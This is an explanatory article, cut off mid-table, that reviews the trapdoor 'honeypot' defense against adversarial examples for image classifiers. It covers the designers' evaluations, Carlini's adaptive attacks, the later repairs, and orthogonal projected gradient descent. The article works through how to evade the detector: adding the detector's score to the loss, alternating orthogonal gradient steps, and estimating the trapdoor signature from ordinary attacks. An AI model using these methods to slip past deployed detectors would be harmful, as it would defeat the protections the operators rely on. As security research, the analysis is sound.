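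*InverTune* (2025) describes a similar result in models trained to match pictures with captions. Adversarial examples moved toward the backdoor's target class but stayed far from triggered pictures in the feature space. A trapdoor detector would probably miss such attacks because it checks for resemblance to the trapdoor, not to the target class.

*GARD* (2026) compares perturbations of the whole picture (global) with perturbations of a small area (local), ranking 1,000 classes by how much each gains in probability. For the BadVision backdoor, the target class ranked first under a global perturbation and 218th under a local one. For the BadCLIP backdoor, the target ranked first under a local perturbation and 147th under a global one. The local perturbation didn't need to match the trigger's position or size.

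If the same holds for ordinary classifiers, the trapdoor's shape is a poor match for the attacks it is meant to catch. Shan and colleagues used small fixed patches, while PGD can change every pixel a little. A pattern spread over the whole image, faint enough for an attacker to reproduce within the perturbation budget, might attract more of these attacks. None of the independent studies tested such a pattern on a model with a trapdoor for every label, and Shan and colleagues left other patterns to future work.

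## What did the designers' own tests show?

Small fixed patches did well in practice against attackers who didn't know about them, though in theory they may be a poor match for gradient attacks. Shan, Wenger and colleagues report in *Using Honeypots to Catch Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2019, revised for publication in 2020) that their detector caught nearly all such attacks. They also tried to remove the trapdoors and to find ways around them, but those tests are less convincing, and some of the most informative ones appear in detail only in a preprint from November 2019.

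### Attackers who don't know about the trapdoors

The researchers tested trapdoored models for MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and YouTube Face against six targeted attacks. PGD took 100 steps within a perturbation limit of 8, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) took one large step within the same limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack and its variant, Elastic Net, have no fixed limit and search for the smallest change that works. SPSA uses small random changes instead of gradients to find what lowers the loss. BPDA approximates the gradient in networks that contain a step with no usable gradient.

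With a trapdoor for every label and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector flagged these shares of the adversarial examples:

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | Elastic Net | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 95.6% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YouTube Face | 94.0% | 100% | 96.1% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 100% |

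At a false positive rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%. The 2019 results were somewhat worse, with a low of 87% for SPSA on YouTube Face at a false positive rate of 5%. On the same dataset, the trapdoors lowered accuracy on normal pictures by 1.4 percentage points, the largest loss in either version. Between the two versions, the researchers switched to a larger face-recognition network and changed how many trapdoored pictures they trained on, so the two sets of figures come from different models.

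The six attacks are similar in that all try to lower the loss on the target label and none takes the detector into account. Shan and colleagues call BPDA the strongest known attack, but its strength is against defenses that hide their gradients. A trapdoored model is an ordinary network whose gradients anyone with the weights can compute, so BPDA has nothing to approximate and amounts to PGD. FGSM is a weak attack. In the preprint, Shan and colleagues put its success rate against trapdoored models at about 20%, so detecting its output is not much of an achievement.

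The designers also compared the trapdoor detector with two others. Feature squeezing smooths the picture and checks whether the network's output changes, and LID estimates the number of dimensions in which the network's activations vary around an input. The trapdoor detector had an AUC of at least 0.97 in every test, while LID's AUC fell as low as 0.87 and feature squeezing's as low as 0.66.

LID did much worse against high-confidence attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting that makes it continue until the target label's score exceeds all others by a chosen margin. When Shan and colleagues raised this setting from 0 to 50, LID caught fewer than 2% of the adversarial examples on every model. The trapdoor detector caught 97% to 100% at settings from 0 to 100, and 100% at settings above 80. Shan and colleagues explain that a high-confidence attack is less likely to get stuck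 in a shallow dip and more likely to follow the strong shortcut the trapdoor provides. If they are right, the shallow dips are still there, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection should look for them instead of aiming for high confidence.

### How closely the attacks resembled the trapdoor

To check that the trapdoors caused these results, Shan and colleagues compared the features of normal and attacked pictures with those of pictures carrying the patch. On the trapdoored models, attacked pictures were clearly more similar to the patched ones than normal pictures were, but on the original models there was no clear difference. This is good evidence that planting a trapdoor changes what attacks produce. The comparison doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from the trapdoor itself, because only the trapdoored models give attacked and patched pictures the same label.

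The attacked pictures usually didn't look like the patched ones. In the preprint, Shan and colleagues mention that only the Carlini–Wagner and Elastic Net attacks preserved the trapdoor patterns, even when the patterns were very obvious. The other four attacks evidently reached similar features by changing the pixels differently, as expected when the limit on pixel changes rules out copying the patch.

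The preprint also gives average cosine similarities to the trapdoor, in a discussion of why detection was worst on YouTube Face:

| Labels protected | Normal pictures | Attacked pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| all 1,283 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

A similarity of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of about 64 degrees, far from the near-identity that Theorem 1 assumes. The detector still worked because normal pictures were even less similar to the trapdoor.

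With all labels protected, attacked pictures came much closer to the trapdoor, but so did normal ones. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping 1,283 trapdoors distinct from one another and from normal pictures. The comparison itself may also contribute if the detector compares a normal picture with the signature for its own label, as the 2020 procedure requires, because the two already share that label. Whatever the cause, the attacker's task is easier, since lowering the similarity from 0.90 to 0.76 would be enough to make an attacked picture look like an average normal one.

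The details of the patch mattered fairly little against unaware attackers. Shan and colleagues varied them on GTSRB models with one protected label, again at a false positive rate of 5%. The detection rate stayed above 80% for patches covering from 1.5% to 88% of the picture and for each of 50 random positions, and above 83% for mask ratios below 0.3.

Adding more trapdoors for the same label did not help. Detection fell to as low as 75.4% for some attacks with 2 to 20 copies of the patch in different places, and to as low as 88% with patches of different intensities in one place. The researchers suggest that a normal picture is more likely to resemble one of many trapdoors by chance, and that an attack may end up at a mixture of several trapdoors that is hard to match with any single one.

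### Removing the trapdoors

An attacker who knows about the trapdoors might try to obtain a copy of the model without trapdoors, compute adversarial examples on the copy, and submit them to the real model. This works only if the examples transfer, meaning the real model also gives them the target label.

Neuron pruning is one way to make such a copy. It deletes neurons that seem redundant, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Shan and colleagues found that pruning lowered accuracy on normal pictures by more than 32%. Fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from the pruned models worked on the trapdoored ones.

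They also tried Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector that several of them had helped develop. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to other pictures, then looks for labels whose pattern is unusually small. When every label has a trapdoor, none stands out. In the preprint, Shan and colleagues report anomaly scores of 1.45 for GTSRB, 1.58 for CIFAR-10 and 1.76 for YouTube Face, all below the threshold of 2.

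This result matters less than it seems because, although Neural Cleanse won't reveal whether a model contains trapdoors, the skilled attacker already knows that it does. They can ignore the anomaly scores and treat the patterns the search finds as estimates of the trapdoors. Shan and colleagues don't report how closely these patterns match the real trapdoors.

In a surrogate attack, the attacker sends the real model many synthetic pictures, trains a substitute on the labels it returns, and computes adversarial examples on the substitute, without using the real model's weights. Shan and colleagues tested this on GTSRB with one protected label. The detector caught more than 95% of the examples from each of the six attacks, because the substitute had also learned the trapdoor. In the preprint, they had given two figures for a similar test with 100 trapdoors on the label, an average of 93% and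 100%, without reconciling them. Both versions still support the claim that copying a model's behavior can copy its trapdoors.

The oracle attacker knows the exact patch and can train the model to stop responding to it. This is called unlearning, and it reduced the trapdoor's success rate from 99% to about 2%. On GTSRB, the detector then caught only 7.42% of the adversarial examples computed on the cleaned model, hardly more than the 5% of normal pictures that it flags by mistake. But those examples rarely fooled the trapdoored model. Finally, Shan and colleagues gave the attacker the original model from before the trapdoors, and transfer was rarer still. The table shows the lowest and highest transfer rates among the six attacks:

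| Model used to compute the examples | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | YouTube Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| trapdoored model after unlearning | 0–4.7% | 0–6.7% | 0–4.1% |
| original model | 0–3.0% | 0–2.8% | 0–2.1% |

### What the low transfer rates prove

Shan and colleagues call the result for the original model definitive, but neither set of transfer results includes a control. The researchers could have trained two ordinary networks on the same data from different random starting weights, computed targeted examples on one, and counted how many the other assigned to the target label. A rate of 40% would have meant that the trapdoors caused most of the reduction in transfer, while a rate of about 3% would have meant that they had nothing to do with it.

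The researchers made each unlearned model from the trapdoored model itself, so one would expect the two to be more alike than two separately trained networks. The low transfer of attacks between them therefore suggests that the trapdoor, or the process of removing it, changes where attacks succeed.

But the choice of attacks also kept transfer low. The Carlini–Wagner and Elastic Net attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label, so at the default confidence setting they stop just past the boundary between two labels. If the boundary lies slightly elsewhere in the other network, the example fails. FGSM could not have transferred often, since in the preprint it succeeded only about 34% of the time on the clean models it attacked. An attacker who needed transfer would raise the confidence setting or attack several cleaned copies at once, and Shan and colleagues report neither.

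An attacker who has the weights doesn't need transfer to fool the classifier, because attacks computed directly on the trapdoored model already do that. The attacker still has to evade the detector, and a cleaned copy might help. The attacker could search for a picture that gets the target label from both the cleaned copy and the trapdoored model. Because the copy no longer responds to the patch, a picture that fools both probably relies on something else. The reported tests used examples computed on the copy alone.

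### Attacks that try to avoid the trapdoor

The 2019 preprint describes three attacks that target the trapdoored model directly while trying to avoid the trapdoor. All three modify the Carlini–Wagner attack, and Shan and colleagues tested them on GTSRB models at a false positive rate of 5%.

The first is based on the idea that trapdoors attract attackers who want the smallest possible change. The ordinary attack minimizes

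‖x′ − x‖ + c · L(x′, t)

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and c sets the weight of the loss on the target label. The modified attack minimizes

max(‖x′ − x‖ − R, 0) + c · L(x′, t)

so a change costs nothing until its size exceeds R. As R increased from zero to infinity, the detection rate fell from 100% to 90.31%, and the average change grew from 0.05 to 0.53.

The formula assigns zero penalty to any change smaller than R, so it doesn't discourage small changes, although Shan and colleagues describe R as a lower bound that prevents them. It also doesn't push the attack away from the trapdoor, so the attack can still follow the same shortcut as before.

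They also call the larger changes "likely prohibitively" large. If the sizes refer to pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, which would fit the other numbers they give, this is wrong. A PGD attack that moves all 3,072 values of a GTSRB picture by the full budget of 8/255 makes a change of size

√3072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74

which is more than three times as large as 0.53.

The second attack lowers the learning rate, which sets how far the search moves at each step. A search that takes large steps can jump over a narrow natural dip and land in the trapdoor's wide valley, while one that takes small steps may settle in the dip. Shan and colleagues tested this with two injection ratios and got these detection rates:

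| Injection ratio | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 86.9% | 80.8% |
| 50% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 93.6% |

At the lowest learning rate and the lower injection ratio, almost one adversarial example in five got past the detector. The attacker needed more computing time but no knowledge of the patch or the signature. The researchers attribute this to the slow search, which can find adversarial examples that existed before the trapdoor was added. The result is direct evidence against the idea that every attack will take the planted shortcut.

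The designers responded by training on a higher ratio of trapdoored pictures, which they say smooths out the other dips. This helped, but 6% of the examples still got through, and raising the ratio also lowers accuracy on normal pictures somewhat. In the 2020 version, Shan and colleagues list an injection ratio of 0.1 for GTSRB, close to the setting at which the slow attack had worked best. They still describe the attack in that version as largely ineffective and refer readers to the preprint for the numbers.

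The third attack belongs to the oracle attacker, who knows the trapdoor and adds the detector's similarity score to the objective:

‖x′ − x‖ + c · L(x′, t) + λ · cos( g(x′), g(x + Δ) )

The attack uses a joint loss of a kind that had already defeated many other detectors. It rewards features that get the target label and penalizes their similarity in direction to the trapdoor's features. The defender compares a random selection of neurons, so the attacker has to guess which ones and computes the similarity term on its own selection. Shan and colleagues report that the detection rate fell by 18.84 percentage points to 76.59%, and that the changes to the input became 6.3 times as large. They conclude that even an attacker with perfect knowledge has limited success.

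Small differences between these results don't mean much. The preprint reports detection rates of both 100% and 96.30% for the unmodified Carlini–Wagner attack on a GTSRB model with one protected label, and the drop it reports for the joint loss implies a third baseline of about 95.4%. The first attack's effect of nearly 10 points is therefore not much larger than the variation between baselines. The effects of the slow attack and the joint loss are harder to explain by that variation.

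### How the claims changed

In November 2019, Shan and colleagues wrote that even attackers with full access to the model could not stop their algorithms from producing easily detected examples. But the researchers' own slow attack had already avoided this almost 20% of the time. Their conclusion was more cautious, calling trapdoors generally robust, with detection above 75% even against attackers willing to use a great deal of computation and make very large changes to the input.

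In a later draft, Shan and colleagues claimed to have confirmed that the defense was robust against oracle attackers with perfect knowledge of the trapdoor. In the published version, they acknowledge that two attacks by Carlini effectively break the basic defense. They dropped the details of the slow attack and the minimum-size attack to make room for Carlini's attacks, and they present their repairs as preliminary.

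The designers treated the detection rate against the oracle attacker as a lower bound on the defense's performance, reasoning that no attacker could know more. But an attacker can know everything about a trapdoor and still not make the best use of that knowledge. Testing one attack therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case detection rate, since a better attack may be detected less often.

Of these tests, only the joint loss targeted the signature itself, and its success depends on the weight λ, the step size, the number of steps and the starting point. Shan and colleagues report a single detection rate for this attack and no search over these settings. When Carlini searched more carefully, the detection rate for the basic version of the defense fell to 0%.

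## How did attacks steer around the trapdoors?

Carlini needed about two and a half hours to break the basic version of the defense. The designers had sent him their source code, which at that point covered only CIFAR-10 and three of their six attacks. He started recording his screen before he opened the code and kept recording throughout. Carlini (2020) published the recording, with a voiceover and a list of timestamps, in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*.

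The first three quarters of an hour contain no attack on the detector. Carlini set up his tools, wrote an ordinary PGD attack and checked that it gave the results the designers had reported. Without that check, a mistake in his own setup could have passed for a break. He then improved the attack in stages:

| Time into the recording | Change to the attack | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes | tuned parameters and a slightly modified loss | 0.40 |
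| 116 minutes | a loss that switches between the attacker's two goals | 0.25 |
| 142 minutes | further tuning and longer runs | 0.017 |

With an AUC of 0.40, the detector was doing worse than guessing, and Carlini confirmed this by running his adversarial examples through a clean copy of the designers' code. *A Partial Break* describes the attack in two steps, with AUCs of 0.46 and 0.02. The 0.46 is slightly higher than the 0.40 in the recording, probably because the settings differed.

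### Adding the detector's score to the loss

In the simpler setting, the attacker has both the trapdoored model and the signature S of the target label t. Carlini's first attack is a joint loss whose second term is the detector's own similarity score:

joint loss = L(x′, t) + 8 · cos( g(x′), S )

He ran 100 iterations of gradient descent on this loss within the designers' own perturbation budget, which gave the AUC of 0.46.

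Shan and colleagues had tried almost the same attack, but their objective also included the size of the change, ‖x′ − x‖. Carlini's doesn't need that term because his attack clips the picture after every step to keep it within the budget. A penalty on size needs a weight that somebody has to tune, whereas gradient descent easily handles a simple geometric limit on the pixels. Bryniarski and colleagues give this as the reason researchers moved from searching for the smallest successful change to searching within a fixed limit. A detector brings the tuning problem back because "the detector must not flag this picture" is a complicated condition on the pixels that clipping can't enforce.

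An AUC of 0.46 is bad, but a detector with that score can still catch many attacks. Suppose an attack fails on 46% of pictures, which all look more suspicious to the detector than any normal picture, and succeeds on the other 54%, which all look less suspicious than any normal picture. The AUC is then 0.46, but the detector still catches 46% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, so Carlini had good reason to continue working on the attack.

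### Why a weighted sum falls short

The joint loss can rank a failed attack above a successful one. Take three altered versions of a picture, with invented numbers and a detection threshold of 0.8. Let L be the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target label. The last three columns show the joint loss for different values of λ, the weight on the similarity:

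| Probability of target label | Similarity to signature | Outcome | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | not the target label | 3.60 | 4.20 | **5.40** |
| 60% | 0.75 | success | 2.01 | **3.51** | 6.51 |
| 99% | 0.95 | flagged | **1.91** | 3.81 | 7.61 |

The bold entries are the lowest in their columns. With a weight of 8, the sum is lowest for a picture that looks very innocent but doesn't have the target label. With a weight of 2, it is lowest for one that fools the classifier but sets off the detector. The picture the attacker needs has the lowest sum only for weights between about 2.5 and 5.5, a range the attacker doesn't know in advance.

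Bryniarski and colleagues call the underlying problem perturbation waste. An attack wastes its budget when it satisfies one condition by a wide margin and still fails the other. In the first row, the attack has lowered the similarity far below 0.8, which is no more useful than lowering it just below 0.8. It could have used some of those pixel changes to raise the probability of the target label.

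They add that a weight may suit the end of a search but not the beginning. With cross-entropy, as the attack raises the target label's score, the loss changes at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability of that label. At p = 1% the rate is 0.99, and at p = 99% it is 0.01. The pull toward the target label therefore becomes about a hundred times weaker during a successful attack, while the pull away from the signature need not weaken. Early on, the classifier's term can dominate and lead the search into the trapdoor. Later the detector's term takes over and has to move the picture out again, which may lose the target label.

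### One goal at a time

Carlini's stronger attack pursues only one goal at each iteration instead of minimizing a weighted sum of both, so it needs no weight λ. If the picture lacks the target label, the attack pushes the picture toward that label. Otherwise, it lowers the picture's similarity to the signature.

An attack that alternates between moving toward the target label and moving away from the trapdoor's signature can keep undoing its own progress, because the two gradients, as Bryniarski and colleagues observe, often point in nearly opposite directions. If the quickest way to the label leads through the trapdoor, every step toward the label raises the similarity to the signature, and the next step away from the signature may lose the label again. An orthogonal step avoids this by leaving out the part that would affect the other goal.

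Call the gradient of the classifier's loss a and the gradient of the detector's similarity b. Both have one component per pixel value. The attacker wants a step v that keeps as much of a as possible but leaves the similarity unchanged. For a very small step, the similarity changes in proportion to the dot product v · b, so this has to be zero. Subtracting some multiple c of b from a gives

v = a − c · b, with v · b = a · b − c · ‖b‖² = 0

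and therefore c = (a · b) / ‖b‖². The orthogonal step is

v = a − ( (a · b) / ‖b‖² ) · b

To target the detector instead, the attacker swaps a and b. In both cases, the attacker moves the picture a short distance in the direction opposite v to lower the loss or the similarity, then clips the total change to stay within the budget.

For a picture with only two pixel values, let the classifier gradient be (3, 1) and the detector gradient (1, 1). Their dot product is 4 and the squared length of the detector gradient is 2, so c = 2 and

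v = (3, 1) − 2 · (1, 1) = (1, −1)

The dot product of (1, −1) with (1, 1) is zero, as required. Its dot product with the classifier gradient is 2, so a step against v still lowers the classifier's loss.

In this example, an ordinary step would also have lowered the similarity, so the attacker gives up that reduction by using the procedure. The procedure helps when the two goals conflict. If the detector gradient is (−1, −1), an ordinary step against (3, 1) raises the similarity. The formula again gives (1, −1), and a step against that leaves the similarity unchanged. The attacker moves toward the label more slowly, with the loss falling about 45% as fast as it would for a step of the same length along the full gradient.

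With two pixel values, the orthogonal step can move along only one line. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so removing one direction leaves 3,071. The attacker would be stuck only if the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, since v would then be zero. This is a geometric reason to expect that a trapdoor can't block every route to a label, though the remaining routes may not reach it within the budget.

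The formula printed in *A Partial Break* differs from this standard projection, so anyone rebuilding the attack should start from the derivation. Without the division by the squared length, the first example would give (3, 1) − 4 · (1, 1) = (−1, −3), whose dot product with the detector gradient is −4 instead of 0.

The formula in the later paper by Bryniarski and colleagues has a different problem. Read in the usual way, it subtracts from the classifier gradient the projection of the detector gradient *onto the classifier gradient*. In the example, that gives (1.8, 0.6), which is (3, 1) scaled down. The text describes the step as orthogonal to the detector gradient, so this looks like a slip in the notation.

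Even with the right formula, the separation is only approximate. A longer step can still change the other score, and the direction can change if the attack clips the step or uses the version of PGD that keeps only the sign of each component. With three pixel values, for example, the step (2, −1, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 1, 1), but its signs (1, −1, −1) are not. The attack can tolerate these errors because it checks the picture again at every iteration and returns to whichever goal they have set back.

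### What the result means

Alternating with orthogonal steps lowered the AUC to 0.02. The detector caught none of the adversarial examples even at a false positive rate of 10%, which makes detection easier than the usual 5%.

An AUC of 0.02 nearly implies this result. If a detector catches a share d of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10%, it catches at least as many at every higher rate, so the area under the curve is at least 0.9 · d. With an AUC of 0.02, d can't exceed about 2.2%. For the joint loss, which has an AUC of 0.46, the same calculation allows a detection rate of up to 51%.

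The AUC fell so far below 0.5 because the attack kept lowering the similarity after the picture had the target label. In 98% of comparisons between an attacked and a normal picture, the normal one looked more like the trapdoor. A defender could flag pictures that are unusually *unlike* the trapdoor, but the attacker could then stop lowering the similarity once it matched that of an average normal picture.

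Carlini's adversarial examples avoided the trapdoor while staying within the limit on pixel changes set by the defense's designers. Ordinary PGD had failed to find such examples because its loss did not favor them over ones that used the trapdoor.

### Why hadn't the designers' own attack worked?

Carlini's joint loss has the same two main components as the attack the trapdoor designers had used to test their defense against an oracle attacker. The defense had still detected 76.59% of the adversarial examples from the designers' attack, and Carlini could not explain why that attack had failed.

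The designers' attack required guessing which neurons the detector compared. It also minimized the size of the change, so it needed two weights, one for the target label and one for the similarity.

This last difference may have mattered most. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the designers' joint-loss attack changed a picture by only about 0.3 in total, while the usual PGD budget allows 1.74. The search may have stayed so far below that limit because its objective penalized larger changes. Nobody has tested this explanation by rerunning the attack without the size term.

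Such failures were common at the time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, even though their creators had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Carlini cites the paper for its advice to keep the loss simple and for attacks on other defenses that took a similar amount of time. After the session, he said that breaking defenses is often "a purely mechanical process without much deep thought required". His recording supports that description, since its biggest ideas are a better objective and more iterations, though not everyone starts with his experience.

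### Attacking without the signature

So far the attacker has known S. Carlini pointed out that an attacker who has only the model can estimate the signature from it.

The attacker first runs an ordinary attack, such as PGD, on many pictures with the same target label, without trying to avoid the trapdoor. If the defense works as intended, the resulting adversarial examples have features similar to those of trapdoored pictures. The attacker averages their feature vectors and uses the result in place of S in the attack.

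The single examples don't have to match the signature closely. Suppose that n feature vectors have the same length, that each has a cosine similarity of c to the signature, and that their deviations from it are unrelated to one another. The deviations then partly cancel, and the average has a similarity to the signature of about

c / √( c² + (1 − c²)/n )

On a YouTube Face model with one protected label, attacked pictures had an average similarity of 0.44 to the trapdoor. Under these assumptions, the average of 10 examples would have a similarity of 0.84, and the average of 100 would have 0.98. With all labels protected, single examples had a similarity of 0.90, and the average of 10 would reach 0.99.

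Real deviations are not fully independent, because all the examples have the label t. Their features share whatever the network associates with that label, and averaging doesn't remove it. But trapdoored pictures also have the label t, so the true signature contains some of the same features. This overlap may even improve the estimate.

The defender can't easily solve this by making the lure weaker. Attacks would then resemble the trapdoor less, so an attacker would need more of them to reconstruct the signature, but the detector would also have less to detect. Limiting queries, which Shan and colleagues relied on in 2019, doesn't help either, because the attacker computes everything on a private copy of the model and sends only the final picture to the protected system. The attacker also doesn't need to know the exact threshold, since they push the similarity as low as possible.

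### Two adversarial examples with orthogonal features

Carlini also made an argument that doesn't depend on estimating the signature well. He claimed that if an attacker can find two adversarial examples whose feature vectors are orthogonal (cosine similarity of zero), the detector can catch at most one of them. An attacker who picks one at random would then escape at least half the time.

For a detector with a single signature, this is true if the threshold is high enough. Scale the two feature vectors u and w and the signature S to length 1, so that the cosine similarities are simply the dot products u · S and w · S. Because u and w are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives

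(u · S)² + (w · S)² ≤ 1

The left side is the squared length of the part of S that lies in the plane of u and w, and a part of S can't be longer than S. If the detector flags both examples, both similarities exceed the threshold φ, so the left side is greater than 2φ². This requires 2φ² < 1, or

φ < 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

At any threshold of about 0.71 or more, at least one of the two examples gets through, but a lower threshold can catch both. The signature (3, 4, 0) from the earlier three-neuron example becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0) when scaled to length 1. Its similarity is 0.6 to the feature vector (1, 0, 0) and 0.8 to (0, 1, 0). A threshold of 0.71 catches only the second, but a threshold of 0.5 catches both.

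Shan and colleagues' figures for YouTube Face fall on both sides of this line. With all labels protected, normal pictures had an average similarity of 0.76. At a 5% false positive rate, 95% of normal pictures have similarities at or below the threshold φ and the rest can't exceed 1, so the average is at most 0.95φ + 0.05. The threshold must therefore have been at least about 0.75, and the argument applies. With one protected label, attacked pictures had an average similarity of 0.44. The designers reported catching more than 93% of them for single-label models, which required a threshold below about 0.55. Two orthogonal examples would not have guaranteed an escape at that threshold.

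More examples would help the attacker there. By the same reasoning, a single signature always catches fewer than 1/φ² mutually orthogonal examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches at most three, so an attacker with ten would get at least seven past the detector.

An attacker may not be able to find such examples, because they must stay within the budget and all have the same label, which tends to make their features similar. If the shared label also partly explains the high average of 0.76 for normal pictures, orthogonal examples are hardest to find in the models where the threshold is high enough for two of them to suffice.

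The 50% limit also no longer holds if the detector has more than one signature for a label, since one signature could match the first example and another the second. Shan and colleagues added extra trapdoors for each label when they amended the defense in response to Carlini's attacks.

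## Did randomized signatures and extra trapdoors repair the defense?

Carlini offered to test the defense after a conference had accepted the paper, so Shan and colleagues had little time to respond before the final version was due. They let the detector compare a random sample of neurons instead of a whole layer, and they allowed each label to have several trapdoors instead of one. In their tests on MNIST, sampling cut the success rate of Carlini's attacks by more than half, but extra trapdoors helped only a little.

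### Comparing a random sample of neurons

In the basic version, the attacker has to lower only one cosine similarity, computed over a whole layer, and can do so without removing the trapdoor's traces. If the signature is again (3, 4, 0) and an attacked picture has the feature vector (3, 4, 20), the first two activations match the signature exactly, but the large third activation changes the vector's direction enough to lower the similarity to 0.24. If the detector leaves out the third neuron, the similarity is 1.

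Sampling can therefore expose an attack that hides the trapdoor behind a few very active neurons. A detector that samples 5% of the neurons leaves out any given neuron 95% of the time, and a given set of ten entirely about 60% of the time. More generally, Shan and colleagues think that avoiding a trapdoor is probably a greedy process, in which the attack makes whatever change helps most at the moment, so adding or removing a few neurons can change the outcome a lot. The defender can also draw a new sample with almost no effort, which keeps the attacker from tailoring a picture to a particular sample.

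But an attacker with only the model and the signature could draw many random sets of neurons at every step, compute the similarity on each, and lower the average. A change that works only when the detector includes one particular neuron would barely lower this average, so the search would favor changes that help on most samples. Shan and colleagues don't describe trying this attack.

A small sample also causes problems for the defender. Similarities computed on few neurons vary more, for normal pictures as well as attacked ones, so the threshold may have to rise to keep the false positive rate at 5%. A detector that samples 5% of the neurons also can't rely on the MNIST network's last layer alone, because that layer has only ten. It has to combine several layers or use a larger one, such as the layer before, which has 512 neurons and would give a sample of about 26.

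### Several trapdoors for one label

Extra trapdoors are meant to cover more of the feature space, so that the detector might catch both orthogonal examples in Carlini's argument. But at thresholds above about 0.71, each signature can catch at most one of a set of mutually orthogonal examples, so an attacker who found ten would get at least five past a detector with five signatures.

Shan and colleagues also suggest that extra trapdoors may remove some of the adversarial examples that the network would otherwise have. They compare this to randomized smoothing, a defense that averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

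There were already reasons to doubt that more trapdoors would help. An attacker who knows five signatures can add five penalties to the loss, or remove five directions from each step instead of one. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so at least 779 directions remain. In the designers' 2019 tests against unaware attackers, adding trapdoors for the same label had also lowered the detection rate.

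### The tests on MNIST

Shan and colleagues tested both changes on MNIST models with every label protected. For each number of trapdoors, they trained five models, to average out the effect of random placement, and ran ten attacks on each. They let the attacks use far more computation than usual, for example by running 10,000 iterations instead of stopping at convergence, and considered this a reasonable effort for an attacker. They also assumed the attacker knows how many trapdoors each label has.

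In what Shan and colleagues call the oracle signature attack, the attacker uses the exact trapdoor to compute its signature at any layer, then searches for an adversarial example as far from that signature as possible. When the detector did not sample neurons, nearly 90% of these attacks fooled the classifier and got past the detector. When it used a random 5% of the neurons, about 40% did. Extra trapdoors had only a slight effect, which they attribute to the attacker knowing how many there are.

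In the vault attack, the attacker doesn't know the signature and estimates it from the features of ordinary adversarial examples. If a label has several trapdoors, the attacker sorts these features into one group per trapdoor and estimates a signature from each. This works less well if an attack ends up at a mixture of several trapdoors, which the designers had earlier suspected can happen. The detector caught more of these attacks, and Shan and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated signatures, which they expect an attacker could reduce with more effort. Several trapdoors again helped only slightly on their own, but combined with 5% sampling they reduced the attack's success to below 40%.

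These are real improvements over the basic version, but a 40% attack success rate is high for a defense that had seemed to catch nearly everything. The figure is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction if each of the 50 attacks behind it used a single picture.

Drawing a new sample for every input could also help an attacker who is free to try again. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 78% of the time. The real figure depends on how often failures come from an unlucky sample rather than a bad adversarial example, which can't be determined from the success rate alone. Repeated rejections might also alert the defender.

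The choice of attack matters too. Shan and colleagues describe both attacks as joint optimization, but Carlini's strongest attack on the basic version alternated between the two goals with orthogonal steps.

The designers concluded that sampling shows some promise, but that "clearly much more work is needed" on repairs and on stronger attacks. They also took the success of Carlini's attacks as evidence that people who propose defenses should test them harder, with attacks built for the specific defense.

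### Orthogonal projected gradient descent

In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues, including Carlini, turned the method Carlini had used on the trapdoors into a stronger, general attack on detectors. They wanted to avoid perturbation waste, which occurs when an attack overshoots one goal while the other remains unmet.

They tested two versions of the attack. The simpler one, selective gradient descent, works on one goal at a time, as Carlini's attack did, but takes ordinary steps. It never adds the two gradients, so it doesn't matter if one is much larger than the other. The other version, orthogonal projected gradient descent, uses orthogonal steps. Both keep lowering the detector's score even after the detector would accept the picture, so the resulting adversarial example may also get past a much stricter detector.

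Bryniarski and colleagues measure success with SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's false positive rate is N%. An attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target label and the detector accepts the picture. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that every attack gets the target label and the detector rejects 6% of them, or that 94% get the target label and the detector rejects none of those. The AUC measures only how the detector ranks pictures, whatever label the classifier gives them, so it can't show how many attacks succeed.

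They report the attack's success rate at a 5% false positive rate (SR@5), the usual setting, and at 50% (SR@50), an extreme case. At 50%, the detector rejects half of all normal pictures, which no working service could accept, so if the attack still succeeds, the defender has no useful threshold.

The attackers converted trapdoored models published by Shan and colleagues from one programming framework to another. To check the conversion, they ran FGSM, a simple one-step attack. It cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector recognized the adversarial examples with an AUC of 0.994, so the converted defense still worked against an attack not designed to evade it.

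They then attacked the trapdoor defense and three other detectors, choosing each target label at random from the wrong ones. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognize the activations that attacks produce. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that first transforms the picture. The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighboring pixels. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt this last one in simplified form and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the others on CIFAR-10. The table gives the success rates for two perturbation budgets:

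| Detector | Attack | Budget 0.01, SR@5 | Budget 0.01, SR@50 | Budget 8/255, SR@5 | Budget 8/255, SR@50 |
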